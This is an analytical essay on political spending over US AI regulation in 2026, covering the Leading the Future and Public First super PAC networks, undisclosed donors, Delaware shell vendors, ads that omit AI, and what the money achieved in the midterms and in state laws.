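Economist Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a company can outspend the public even when both have the same amount at stake. Suppose a rule would be worth $50 to each of 340 million Americans, or $17 billion altogether, which is about what Anthropic's owners would lose from a 1 percent fall in its value. Someone who gives $20 to a campaign for the rule barely changes its chance of passing, and if it passes, they get their $50 whether or not they gave. So nearly everyone leaves the giving to others, and the campaign raises very little. A company with $17 billion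 at stake can pay for a whole campaign by itself and expect to come out ahead even if the campaign has only a small chance of working.

Olson's argument also applies within an industry. Every developer benefits if Congress chooses lighter rules, including those that gave nothing, so each would like the others to pay. Olson expected the members with the most to gain to pay more than their share. Leading the Future fits this fairly well, since four people gave nearly all of its disclosed money. This may also partly explain why political budgets are small, since a company that can rely on someone else's super PAC has less need to fund its own.

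Large groups can organise if they offer members something that outsiders don't get. Unions do this by helping members at work as well as campaigning for them. They are among the few funders of AI campaigns that represent large numbers of ordinary people. Groups also organise more easily when the harm is local. The Campaign Legal Center cites a Gallup poll in which 70 percent of Americans opposed building data centres in their area. A family living beside a proposed site has much more to lose than the average voter, and needs to persuade only a few hundred neighbours and a planning board.

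National campaigns have to rely more on rich donors. Philanthropists can fund a cause that benefits them no more than anyone else, and much of the work on AI risk exists because a few of them did. But they choose which of the public's concerns to address. Moskovitz and Tallinn were worried about catastrophe, and people worried about losing a job to AI or paying more for electricity depend on another billionaire sharing their concern.

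## Which side's interests are harder to see?

Neither side is consistently more open. Leading the Future names the donors behind its election ads, whereas most of the money behind Public First's ads comes from donors the public cannot identify. But Leading the Future conceals which firms it hires, its nonprofit does not name donors either, and both networks run ads that never mention AI.

A campaign can hide who is paying, what the payer stands to gain, or what the message is about, and disclosing one reveals little about the others. Anyone who saw American Mission's ad calling a Texas candidate a "MAGA warrior" could have looked up the group's donors in a federal database. Few viewers would have thought to, because nothing in the ad suggested that it was part of a fight over AI laws.

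### Who pays for the election ads?

Public First Action had given its three super PACs $24.3 million, according to filings Koltai examined at the start of November. None of this should be Anthropic's money, since the company barred the group from using its gifts in elections. People who gave to the super PACs under their own names contributed only about $4 million. So roughly 85 percent of the network's election money came from donors the public cannot identify.

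| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Super PAC money from named donors | $76 million | About $4 million |
| Super PAC money from unnamed donors | None reported | $24.3 million |
| All money from unnamed donors | Unknown, perhaps $24 million | About $60 million by June 2026 |
| Companies that gave openly | Perplexity, $100,000 | Anthropic, $40 million, none of it for elections |

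The $24 million in the table is an estimate of what Leading the Future's nonreporting groups had raised by January, based on the gap between the network's announced total and its filings.

Transformer criticised Public First Action for this in April, pointing out that the group lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI policy issue. The group declined to comment on its donors. Michael Cohen, who gave $500,000 under his own name, told the outlet that the arrangement "seems pretty standard".

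Some donors may have good reasons to stay anonymous. An engineer at Google or OpenAI who pays for ads supporting strict rules risks annoying their employer. But anonymity would also protect an early Anthropic investor with billions of dollars in shares. Axios reported that Public First Action took in $20 million in ten days in late June, none of it from Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell whether thousands of worried people gave that money or a single very rich person did.

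Leading the Future is more transparent, though its filings are not perfectly clear. The complaint that Campaign Legal Center (2026) filed against its two arms lists $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and another $50 million from their firm. But Leading the Future had raised only $75.1 million, including $25 million from the Brockmans, so the founders' $50 million and the firm's must be the same money. The law bars federal contractors such as Perplexity from giving to super PACs, and Transformer reports that Perplexity's $100,000 came through a technically separate entity called Perplex AI.

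The funding of the network's nonprofit, Build American AI, is much harder to trace. It had received $500,000 from Leading the Future by the end of 2025, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*, and nobody outside the group knows whether AI companies or executives have given to it directly. Koltai puts Leading the Future's total payments at about $52 million, of which $40 million went to its two main super PACs and at least $3 million to a Florida committee. That leaves at most about $9 million for everything else, so if Build American AI has spent more than that, other donors must have paid the rest.

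The public will not learn even the size of these nonprofits' budgets until the groups file their annual tax returns, according to Transformer. With an extension, a group that uses the calendar year can file its 2026 return as late as November 2027, a year after the election.

Anthropic announced its gifts to Public First Action, though the law did not require it to. No company has said that it gave to Build American AI. But Anthropic revealed the ban on election spending only after a reporter's question. Public First Action was less open than Anthropic. When Transformer asked in April how much of the group's money could go into elections, it got no answer.

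### The Delaware companies

Leading the Future's super PACs also hide the names of the firms they pay. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an October analysis by The Intercept, which found that the network had routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. American Mission had paid $17.4 million to Summit Ridge Media Group, and Think Big $21.3 million to Lantern Production Consultants. These payments total $38.7 million, about as much as the whole network spent on candidates.

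Super PACs must report whom they pay as well as who funds them. In its complaint to the Federal Election Commission in May, the Campaign Legal Center alleged that the two companies were shells. Both were formed on 30 October 2025, about a month before American Mission began buying ads. Both listed Nevada mail centres as their addresses, and neither had a website. American Mission had nonetheless reported paying Summit Ridge for television ads, text messages, consulting, website services and banking fees. Summit Ridge's only other known client was a Florida committee that Leading the Future also funded.

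The centre argues that newly formed companies with no public presence could not have done all this work, so other firms must have done it. If Summit Ridge and Lantern only pass the money along, the super PACs have to report the firms that end up with it. Campaign Legal Center's *Ending the Shell Game That Conceals Millions in Election Campaign Spending* suggests two reasons those firms might want to stay hidden. Political consultants usually work for one party, and politicians press them not to help the other, but Leading the Future supports both. Working against AI regulation could also harm a firm's reputation.

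In a statement to *Wired*, Leading the Future defended its tactics as legal. The FEC has not ruled on the complaint, and in October it lacked the quorum to do so. The evidence for shell companies is fairly strong, but it is still one side's case.

The public can't see who earns a living from the campaign. If the super PACs named the real vendors, outsiders could check whether any of the money that went through Delaware reached firms connected with the people who run the network, though there is no evidence that it did. The finding is not evidence of secret donors, because the network's named donors could have supplied all of that money.

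### What do the payers stand to gain?

AI companies obviously want to make money, and the Campaign Legal Center estimates that the American AI market brought in about $41 billion in 2025. It is much harder to find out which rule a particular donor cares about, even when the donor's name is public. Andreessen and Horowitz's firm, for example, has stakes in many young companies, and outsiders can't tell which laws matter most to it without knowing how much of each company it owns.

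Anthropic's share sale has made its finances easier to examine than OpenAI's. Investors who own more than 5 percent of a listed company generally have to disclose their stakes, as do its directors and top executives whatever the size of theirs. But 5 percent of Anthropic is worth almost $90 billion, so an ordinary employee or an early investor can hold a fortune in its shares without appearing in any filing. Even a full list of shareholders would not show whether a given rule would make them richer or poorer.

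The two kinds of secrecy add up on the side that wants stricter rules, because the public doesn't know who gave most of that side's election money and so can't ask what those donors own.

### Ads that leave out AI

Both networks hide what their election campaigns are about. Koltai studied more than 300 online video ad campaigns and found that the two networks often did not mention AI. Public First's super PACs ran ads in Texas for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred. Like Leading the Future's arms, they praised or criticised Trump depending on the audience. *I built a nonpartisan tracker for AI PAC spending* makes the same point about the wider field. Most of the ads were about healthcare, the cost of living and corruption.

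The Texas Tribune reported that in the state's March primaries, American Mission spent about $372,000 airing one ad for Chris Gober. The ad's closest reference to AI was his support for investing in Texas technology to "defeat China". An ad for another Republican, Jessica Steinmann, promised that she would "promote and advance American innovation", alongside mentions of law enforcement and the cost of living. The committees' names don't make their interest in AI clear either. A voter could reasonably assume that Jobs and Democracy PAC is about jobs, or that Defending Our Values PAC is a religious group.

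Advertisers choose subjects that win votes, and these groups have a further reason to avoid mentioning AI. In a poll of more than 3,000 likely voters in Iowa, Michigan and Ohio, about three-quarters said they would be less likely to support a candidate if they knew an AI super PAC had helped that candidate. Guardrails Alliance, which campaigns for tougher rules, commissioned the poll, so the exact figure deserves some caution, but both networks are acting as if they believe AI money puts voters off.

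The omission matters because a network's support is a poor guide to what a candidate thinks. Defending Our Values, on the stricter-rules side, spent about $234,000 on the Republican Alex Mealer. Mealer told the Tribune that she wanted clear, uniform regulations across the country and looked forward to helping turn Trump's AI framework into law. That framework asks Congress to override state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". A Texan who wanted to keep those laws, and found out who was paying for the ads, might still have voted for a candidate who supported overriding them.

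Build American AI's issue ads do talk about AI, but their themes are carefully chosen. According to a *Politico* report quoted in the complaint against the super PACs, the nonprofit's director, Nathan Leamer, said that messages would work better if they emphasised how AI could revive American manufacturing. Some of the ads sound like calls for regulation. Transformer found one with the line "Congress must act now". But apart from its privacy policy, the group's website mentioned regulation only in a letter asking legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Public First Action presents its work as a fight against "Big Tech", though its only disclosed donor, Anthropic, was worth $380 billion at the time.

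### Paid influencers and bought supporters

The nonprofit Build American AI also funded a campaign that began with lifestyle influencers and promoted the American AI industry, according to a *Wired* report cited by the Campaign Legal Center. According to the report's headline, the campaign aimed to frame Chinese AI as a threat. The FEC does not require influencers to tell viewers that a political group is paying them, so viewers may not know who paid for such a video or why.

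AI safety groups have been recruiting online creators too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that they had approached Catherine Goetze, who makes TikTok videos about using AI, and the hosts of Veritasium, a science channel with more than 20 million subscribers. ControlAI, a British nonprofit, said it had teamed up with creators. The Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit that works on extreme risks, has funded a YouTube channel about AI safety. Viewers of such videos at least know that the subject is AI, but they may not know who helped pay for them.

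Build American AI says that more than 500,000 people have signed up as "grassroots" advocates. Transformer calculated that the group had spent between $500,000 and $600,000 on the ads that collected their names, or a little over a dollar each. The people seem to be real, but many may have done nothing except type their details into a web page. The tactic comes from the cryptocurrency industry, where the exchange Coinbase created Stand With Crypto, whose members wrote to Congress and visited the Capitol to ask for policies that Coinbase wanted. A list like this lets a group funded by a few rich people present its demands as those of ordinary voters.

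*The Influence Machine* describes how Tyler Johnston, who runs a watchdog called the Midas Project, traced the operation of an automated news site to consulting firms connected to the network of Leading the Future, a super PAC. More than a third of the site's articles read like paid advocacy. Because the link runs through consultants, it does not show that the super PAC ordered the articles or knew about them.

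### Fellowships and think tanks

Donors can also pay for the people who advise lawmakers. Congress has long let outside organisations fund fellows, who work in its offices for a year or so without being on the public payroll. In October 2023 *Politico* reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was funding fellows to work on AI in congressional offices and federal agencies that were shaping policy on it. The money went through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Critics complained that a billionaire worried about extinction was in effect supplying the government with staff.

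Two months later *Politico* found that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had similarly placed six AI fellows in the Senate, with substantial support from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google, IBM and Nvidia. This story got less attention than the first, and critics of the safety movement's fellowships still seldom mention it.

Horizon says that its funders do not choose its fellows or direct their work. That helps protect against crude influence, but a donor who picks the right programme doesn't need to give orders, because a programme that recruits people interested in catastrophic risk will mostly supply people who think it is important. Similarly, a fellow who hopes to work at Google one day has a reason to be polite about Google. Companies could hide their interest behind a respected scientific association with many other funders, whereas Open Philanthropy published its grants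 to Horizon. Anyone who knew to look could find those grants, but a lobbyist meeting a Senate aide would not necessarily know who paid the aide's salary.

Think tanks raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. Open Philanthropy, which draws on the fortune of a Facebook founder, gave $55 million in 2019 to set up the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which studies AI policy. In 2023 it gave more than $15 million to RAND, a research institute. *Politico* reported that RAND staff helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI. Both grants were public, but few people who read the order would have connected it with Open Philanthropy's money.

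Technology companies have funded research for longer and more widely than the other side has. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla, 2021) found that more than half of the computer science professors at four leading universities whose funding could be traced had received money from large technology companies. This doesn't prove that the money changed anyone's conclusions, and a professor who studies computer chips may have no opinion about AI laws. But a reader can't assume an academic is independent of the industry just because the university is.

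A well-known case suggests how funding might affect what researchers publish even when nobody falsifies anything. In 2017 New America, a Washington think tank, parted with a team of researchers who had praised a European fine against Google. Google and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt had given the think tank more than $21 million. Both Google and New America denied that the company had asked for the split. Whether or not it had, other researchers there now had reason to worry about criticising Google. If any of them decided not to write an article because of that worry, no disclosure form would show it.

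### Officials' investments and careers

Some AI policymakers own stakes in AI companies. In November 2025, the *New York Times* reported that David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, had 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. Sacks denied any conflict of interest, and the White House had given him ethics waivers that allowed him to do the job. The *Times* also found that his public filings did not give the value of his remaining investments.

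The financial interests of members of Congress are somewhat easier to trace. The STOCK Act of 2012 requires them to report their share trades within 45 days, but only in broad bands such as $1,001 to $15,000. The reports can show that a senator owns Nvidia shares, but not always whether the holding is large enough to affect a vote.

Officials who expect to need a job in two years can also guess which companies might offer one, and they don't have to disclose a job that nobody has offered yet. Elizabeth Kelly, who ran the government's AI Safety Institute under Biden, and Tarun Chhabra, who worked on technology at Biden's National Security Council, both later joined Anthropic. Sriram Krishnan moved in the other direction, from partner at Andreessen Horowitz to White House adviser on AI. None of these moves is evidence that anyone changed a policy to please a company.

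### OpenAI's subpoenas

In 2025 OpenAI used the courts to find out who was funding its critics. Elon Musk was suing the company over its restructuring plan, and OpenAI suspected that he was secretly backing nonprofits that opposed the plan. It sent subpoenas for documents to at least seven of them. A sheriff's deputy delivered one to the home of Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode.

According to Calvin, OpenAI asked about Musk and also demanded Calvin's private messages about SB 53, the California AI safety law that Encode had helped to promote. He made this public in October 2025, shortly after the governor signed the law, and said that Musk did not fund Encode. OpenAI described the subpoena as a routine step in the lawsuit. It pointed out that Encode had intervened in the case in support of one of Musk's arguments, and said it was fair to ask who was behind that. But Joshua Achiam,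 a senior OpenAI employee, publicly criticised the subpoenas.

The question about funders was reasonable, because the public needs to know if a rival is secretly paying for criticism that appears independent. The request for messages about SB 53 is harder to justify as part of a dispute over OpenAI's structure, and it put pressure on small groups that could not easily afford lawyers. OpenAI could also use its lawsuit to demand the names of Encode's funders, while Encode had no way to make Build American AI name its funders.

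### Are company motives easier to see?

Critics of the AI safety movement sometimes argue that a company's motives are obvious, whereas the motives of believers and career-minded researchers are hidden. This is partly true. Everyone knows that OpenAI wants to sell its products, so listeners can take that into account. Most people can't tell from a nonprofit's name who funds it, and its staff may seem disinterested even if their jobs depend on the public staying worried. No government form requires people to disclose their beliefs or the jobs they hope to get.

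But believers tend to explain their motives, often at length. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, gave to candidates open to taking AI risks seriously. He told Curi (2026), in *AI safety money floods into political races*, that he gave because he did not want politicians to fear the industry's money. Curi also notes that he is active in New York's effective altruism community. A reader may think Eliosoff is wrong about AI, but he has been open about why he gives.

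Companies can be secretive about specific campaigns. In 2020, a group called the American Edge Project began running ads warning that new restrictions on American technology companies would help China. Facebook had said that it supported the group, but it was not until 2022 that the *Washington Post* reported, from a tax filing, that Facebook had provided all of the group's first $4 million. Facebook's general wish to avoid regulation was obvious, but viewers did not know that the ads were an example of it.

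Believers are not always more open about their interests than companies are. Public First Action's unnamed donors may well be sincere, but they are the largest group of hidden donors whose money has demonstrably reached the 2026 campaigns over AI.

Both versions of the argument assume that one side is motivated by profit and the other by belief or ambition. But Andreessen has been writing about the benefits of technology for years, and he may believe what he writes. People also build careers by opposing regulation. Transformer traces much of the campaign against AI laws to former employees of Targeted Victory, the consulting firm founded by Zac Moffatt of Leading the Future. It also finds that many of the people and tactics came from the cryptocurrency campaign. Consultants like these can move to another industry when the AI debate ends. A researcher who has spent ten years on AI safety would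 find that much harder, and so may have more reason to keep believing that the work is needed.

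## What has the money bought so far?

By December 2026 neither side's spending had produced a federal AI law. Alex Bores, the main target of Leading the Future, lost his primary, but the winner held much the same views on AI. In November Leading the Future lost most of the few competitive races it had entered. Public First did better, but mainly with Democrats, who had a very good year. The spending may also have frightened legislators who weren't attacked, which election results cannot show.

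### The primary in New York's 12th district

Bores was running for an open House seat in Manhattan that Democrats hold easily, so the June primary would effectively decide the winner. As a state assemblyman, he had written the RAISE Act, New York's law for frontier AI developers. Politico's *Silicon Valley’s anti-regulation super PACs lose their fear factor* reports that Leading the Future pledged in November 2025 to keep him out of Congress in retaliation for the bill. The group also promised to oppose other politicians who acted as he had.

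The group spent about $8 million against Bores, and groups that want stricter rules spent nearly $19 million for him. Estimates of Public First's share range from roughly $12 million (Politico) to about $15 million (Stan). Former mayor Michael Bloomberg spent $10 million supporting Bores's main opponent, Micah Lasher, according to Rogelberg.

Lasher won the five-candidate race with 39 percent of the vote, and Bores finished second, a few thousand votes behind. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and, unlike Bores, supports a moratorium on building data centres. In his victory speech he told "the two big AI companies" that he wouldn't take his cues from either of them.

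Both sides could find something to like in the result. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, said that supporters of regulation were trying to spin an embarrassing loss. They had failed to elect a champion of AI regulation despite spending more than twice as much as Leading the Future. Brad Carson of Public First conceded "a tactical defeat" but claimed a "strategic victory", because his side had shown how much money it could raise.

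Nathan Calvin of Encode argues that the attacks helped Bores. He says in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He also found it telling that the group did not celebrate. When Axios asked about the result, Josh Vlasto said only that Leading the Future would keep supporting candidates who favour a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails".

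The rise in the polls is weak evidence for Calvin's argument, because at the same time one side was spending $8 million on attacking Bores, the other was spending $19 million on praising him, and voters were getting to know a candidate most of them had never heard of. The attacks could have lost him thousands of votes while the favourable ads won him more, or they could have made him famous, as Calvin believes. The final result fits both accounts. Rogelberg also reports that Lasher was expected to win, in which case Leading the Future may have spent $8 million to prevent a Bores win that probably would not have happened anyway.

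If Leading the Future wanted to change how this district's representative votes on AI, it gained nothing and may have lost ground. The seat went to someone who had supported the same AI law as Bores and is tougher on data centres. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser who was about to join OpenAI, suggested that the group might have done better to support Bores.

### The general election

Both networks looked successful at the end of June. CNBC counted 26 Leading the Future candidates whose primaries were over, and all except Jesse Jackson Jr. had won. Bores was the only Public First candidate who had lost.

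Leading the Future then became much more cautious. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the same analysis, Leading the Future had spent $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October and still had $34 million in cash. By election day it had spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats.

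The Senate race in South Carolina was the big exception. Stan puts the network's spending on the Republican, Darline Graham, at $4.8 million, though other counts differ. Her opponent, the Democrat Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Andrews promised a state where local people make decisions about their communities, instead of "billionaires or data center companies" in Washington (Hendrix, 2026, *Democrats Target AI, Data Centers, Elon Musk and Big Tech*).

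The table combines the list of each group's results in Gage (2026), *The AI factions*, with race details from White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Group | Side | November results | Party of the candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Lighter rules | Lost in South Carolina, Montana's 1st district and North Carolina's 1st | All three Republicans |
| Alliance for a Better Future | Lighter rules | Four of its Senate candidates lost | All Republicans |
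| Public First | Stricter rules | Gage names five winners and four losers | All four Democrats won, four of five Republicans lost |
| Tomorrow Together | Stricter rules | All six of its targets lost | All Republicans |
| Guardrails Alliance | Stricter rules | All five of its targets lost | Four Republicans, one Democrat |

Some of these results depend on how one counts wins and losses. Leading the Future spent its $509,000 on Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina during her primary, which she won, but Gage counts her November defeat as one of the network's losses. Public First likewise spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques win a primary in Alabama, and he lost in November. The last two groups in the table have a combined total of 11 defeated targets, but only ten different people, because both groups opposed Senator Jon Husted of Ohio. Cryptocurrency groups had spent more than $64 million trying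 to keep him in office.

Leading the Future had one success outside the safe seats. It supported Jared Moskowitz, a Florida Democrat, who beat a Republican whom Public First supported.

In October Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The admission is striking because OpenAI's president gave millions to Leading the Future, but the company had spent months distancing itself from the group, so Altman also had a reason to belittle it. He spoke before the November elections, so he was judging the primaries and the public mood.

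### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC can have a high win rate without changing any result. Suppose it supports 40 candidates who each have a 95 percent chance of winning without its help and five who each have a 50 percent chance. On average, 38 of the first group and two or three of the second would win anyway, which is a win rate of about 90 percent.

White tries to correct for this in her tracker, *Election results*, by separating competitive races from safe ones. She counts a race as competitive if forecasters rate it a toss-up or say it only leans towards one party. If they rate a seat likely or solid for one party, she counts money for the favourite as backing a likely winner.

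The correction sharply lowers the success rate of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency super PAC that Leading the Future copied. Fairshake claimed to have supported the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 percent. White found that its candidates won all 74 races in which they were the favourites but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, about the same as tossing a coin.

White found that cryptocurrency and AI groups, taken together, had backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election, and had spent $74.7 million doing so. This is much stronger evidence about cryptocurrency than about AI, because most of that money went to the Ohio Senate race.

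White's method also applies to AI groups, and it makes Leading the Future's 25 wins in 26 primaries much less impressive. If each candidate already had a 95 percent chance of winning, about 25 would have won anyway. Most of the candidates AI groups support are incumbents, as Kovacevich points out, and incumbents usually win.

But the November losses are also weak evidence that the money does nothing. Three coin tosses will all come up tails one time in eight. Leading the Future's three losing candidates were all Republicans in a year when Republicans did badly, so three losses were more likely than that. Its ads could have added a percentage point or two to each candidate's vote and still left them short.

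A better test would compare each candidate's vote share with forecasts made before the ads ran, across many more than three races. Even then, the groups choose where to spend partly based on private polling, so they may back candidates who were already likely to beat the public forecasts.

### The Democratic wave and anger over data centres

Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, reports that they won control of Congress. That swing alone could explain most of the AI groups' results. The Public First network is a useful comparison because it supported candidates in both parties. Its winning Democrats included Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 1047, in California. Most of its Republicans lost, although Senator Pete Ricketts kept his seat in Nebraska. If voters had cared most about which candidates the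 stricter-rules side supported, those Republicans should have done better.

South Carolina's result also looks less remarkable given the wave. Republicans lost Senate races in Iowa and Kansas, where White records only small sums from AI groups, and in Texas, where she records money from cryptocurrency groups but none from AI groups. Graham might well have lost even if no AI money had supported his opponent. The defeat of Jimmy Gomez, the one Democrat Guardrails Alliance opposed in November, is harder to attribute to the wave, but it is a single race.

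Anger over data centres is the other obvious explanation. Voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to Gage. These results are much clearer evidence of opinion than the congressional ones, because people were voting only on data centres. Politicians had noticed this anger before election day. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis that found Democrats in more than 130 federal and gubernatorial races had run ads against technology companies or data centres.

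It is less clear how many people chose a member of Congress for this reason. In an NBC exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #85*, point out that more voters cited other issues, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The Center for AI Safety, which publishes the newsletter, would have liked to credit AI, so this caution deserves some weight. Earlier in the year, the polling firm Blue Rose Research had ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, although its importance to voters had risen more than that of any other issue. Voters can call AI a major factor when a pollster asks about it directly and still care more about many other issues.

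The effects of the wave and the data centres are hard to separate, because the parties disagree about data centres. *Newsweek* scored every member of Congress from one for sceptics to five for boosters, and on data centres Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97 (Rouhandeh, 2026, *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*). Voters angry about a local data centre and voters angry about the cost of living would often have chosen the same candidate.

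A vote against a data centre also gives Congress little evidence of what voters think about the laws the two networks are fighting over. Someone who objects to a noisy building and a higher electricity bill may have no opinion on whether Congress should override SB 53. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but it had not persuaded most of the voters responsible or chosen the issue they were voting on.

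### The Senate vote on state AI laws

The worst defeat for preemption in Congress happened before either network existed. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The Senate's version tied the moratorium to federal broadband money. Attorneys general from both parties and many Republican governors objected. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican senator from Tennessee, negotiated a shorter moratorium with Ted Cruz, its main champion, then abandoned the deal because she thought it did too little to protect children and musicians. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

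The margin overstates how many senators opposed the moratorium, since Cruz himself voted to remove it once it was clearly going to fail. The vote is still useful evidence about the influence of money, because large technology companies had lobbied for the moratorium and lost, despite spending far more on lobbying than AI safety groups did. They lost partly because state officials did not want to give up their powers. Leading the Future launched the following month.

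Its arrival did not change the result when Republicans tried again later in 2025, this time through the annual defence bill. According to NOTUS, both attempts failed because members of both parties opposed them. President Trump turned to an executive order in December, and in August 2026 was still pressing Congress for preemption, according to the Arizona Capitol Times' *AI super PACs flood money into state elections*. Steve Scalise, then the House majority leader, told CNBC that overriding state laws would be "the foundation of anything we do".

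No one has yet managed to preempt state AI laws, and the main bills in Congress have moved away from doing so. Ted Lieu, a Democrat who helps lead his party's work on AI in the House, described "bipartisan disapproval of preempting with nothing", which leaves open the possibility of accepting preemption in exchange for a strong enough federal law.

Cryptocurrency companies got more for their money than AI companies have. After Fairshake's spending in 2024, Congress passed a major law that gave the industry rules it wanted for stablecoins, which are cryptocurrencies whose value is tied to the dollar or another currency. AI companies are asking for something harder, because preemption would take existing protections away from voters whose state officials are ready to defend them.

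The side that wants stricter rules has not won a federal statute either. Carson told CNBC that he had seen more AI bills and more discussion of them, but he attributed this to concern about powerful new models such as Mythos and Claude Fable. Those models would have worried Congress even if Public First had spent nothing. As long as Congress doesn't act, developers face no binding federal safety rules and states can write their own, so each side gets part of what it wants.

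### How the RAISE Act became weaker

The clearest legislative gain for the side that wants lighter rules came in New York. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul got lawmakers to agree to weaker reporting requirements and to lower the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Leading the Future supported the final law.

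The ads in the $8 million campaign against Bores came too late to change the law, because they were for a primary held six months after Hochul signed it. The threat of them might have helped, since Leading the Future had announced its campaign in November, while Hochul was still deciding. Ordinary lobbying by technology companies might also have helped.

Hochul also had a reason to make the changes without outside pressure. California had passed SB 53 in September, and the changes brought New York's law closer to it. A governor who wanted a safety law but not conflicting state requirements could have made the same choice. Showing that money made the difference would require evidence of what Hochul planned before the companies and the super PAC intervened, such as early drafts or testimony from staff.

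The industry got a weaker version of Bores's law in the state where it had threatened a legislator most loudly, and Bores then lost his race. A successful threat would produce this sequence, so the deterrence claim deserves more attention than Leading the Future's record in November.

### Do legislators fear the money?

Legislators who have never been attacked may still avoid AI bills for fear of being next. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that super PAC strategies are partly about "sending a signal to other politicians". Leading the Future signaled that it would spend heavily against anyone who regulates AI without the industry's agreement, and Public First signaled that it would help them.

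A legislator might think that sponsoring a strict AI bill would bring a 10 percent chance of an $8 million attack, and that such an attack would cut the chance of re-election by 20 percentage points. Sponsoring the bill would then lower the chance of re-election by 2 points on average. A legislator in a safe seat might ignore that, but one who cared little about AI might drop the bill. If 50 legislators made the same calculation and dropped their bills, the group could stop 50 bills while paying for only a few attacks. Winning the races it entered would matter mostly because it kept the threat believable.

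By this reasoning, the New York primary probably made Leading the Future less frightening, even though Bores, its target, lost. He came close, and the attack drew in more than two dollars in support of him for every dollar spent against him. Calvin told Politico that the group had entered the race as "a genuinely frightening force" and left it as one that politicians no longer seemed to fear. Calvin campaigns against the group and wants politicians to believe this. But a person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy told Politico that it was unlikely to attack another candidate so heavily, and politicians who know this have little reason to fear a similar attack.

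But the next target may not get as much help. Public First and its allies put most of their early money into one race that had become a national test, and Kovacevich doubted that there would be another like it. A state legislator in Ohio who faced a $500,000 attack could not count on the same support.

Some legislators have not been deterred. Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, kept promoting an AI transparency bill after the White House pressed him to drop it. He attacked AI super PACs in his campaign for the state Senate and won. Illinois passed its frontier AI law, and members of Congress have introduced several strict bills. But these examples don't show how many other legislators have been deterred into keeping quiet. Only one Republican has sponsored the SAFE AI Act. The others may fear Leading the Future, fear Trump or dislike the bill.

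Researchers could learn more by comparing legislators seeking re-election with those who are retiring, since a super PAC can't threaten to defeat someone who isn't running. Suppose that 30 of 100 members seeking re-election sponsored strict AI bills before Leading the Future launched and 20 did afterwards, while among 50 retiring members the number fell from 15 to 14. Sponsorship would have fallen by 10 percentage points in the first group and 2 in the second, and the 8-point difference might be the effect of the threat.

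| | Sponsored before | Sponsored after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeking re-election (100 members) | 30% | 20% | –10 points |
| Retiring (50 members) | 30% | 28% | –2 points |
| Difference | | | –8 points |

These numbers are invented, and a real comparison would be harder. Retiring members may want jobs with technology companies, so they could also have a reason to avoid offending the industry. Some threatened legislators would introduce a weaker bill instead of none, so researchers would have to compare what the bills require as well as count them. Interviews with former staff could help explain why a bill changed, particularly if drafts from before and after the threat still exist.

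If Bores's strong result in the June primary reduced the fear, sponsorship should have risen afterwards, especially among members who still faced difficult primaries. Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act did become more protective of state laws between June and November. But in those months AI models also became more capable, voters grew angrier about data centres and Democrats won the House, so this one bill isn't enough to show which of these causes was responsible.

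Leading the Future's unspent $20 million is equally ambiguous. It could mean that the group had already frightened everyone and didn't need to spend the money, or that it had learned its ads were backfiring. The network says it is committed to a "multi-cycle effort" and that 2028 will show "who actually cares". What legislators do in 2027 will depend partly on whether they believe the network.

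## Does spending on one side undo spending on the other?

Spending by two opposing sides can cancel out only if they have similar stakes, get similar results from each dollar and want opposite things. In the fight over AI regulation, the two sides come closest to meeting these conditions in congressional elections. They are furthest from meeting them on issues where AI companies agree with one another, and on issues that matter mainly to people who fund neither side.

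### Why rivals might cancel each other out

The economist Gary Becker set out the best-known theory of how rival groups limit each other's influence in *A Theory of Competition Among Pressure Groups for Political Influence* (1983). In his model, groups press the government for subsidies or lower taxes. A group's success depends on how efficiently it produces pressure, how much influence extra pressure brings, how many people belong to each group, and how wasteful the policy is.

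People who lose from a policy fight it harder when it is wasteful. Suppose a subsidy brings an industry $100 million but costs taxpayers $130 million. The taxpayers have $30 million more at stake than the industry. On this theory, competition between selfish groups can push governments away from wasteful policies, even if no group cares about waste as such.

This argument supports the hope that spending on the two sides of AI regulation will cancel out. If a safety rule would cost developers $10 billion and save the public $20 billion in damage, the public has more reason to press for it than developers have to oppose it. But Becker's theory also says that influence depends on how well a group applies pressure, and millions of people with a small stake each are usually bad at it.

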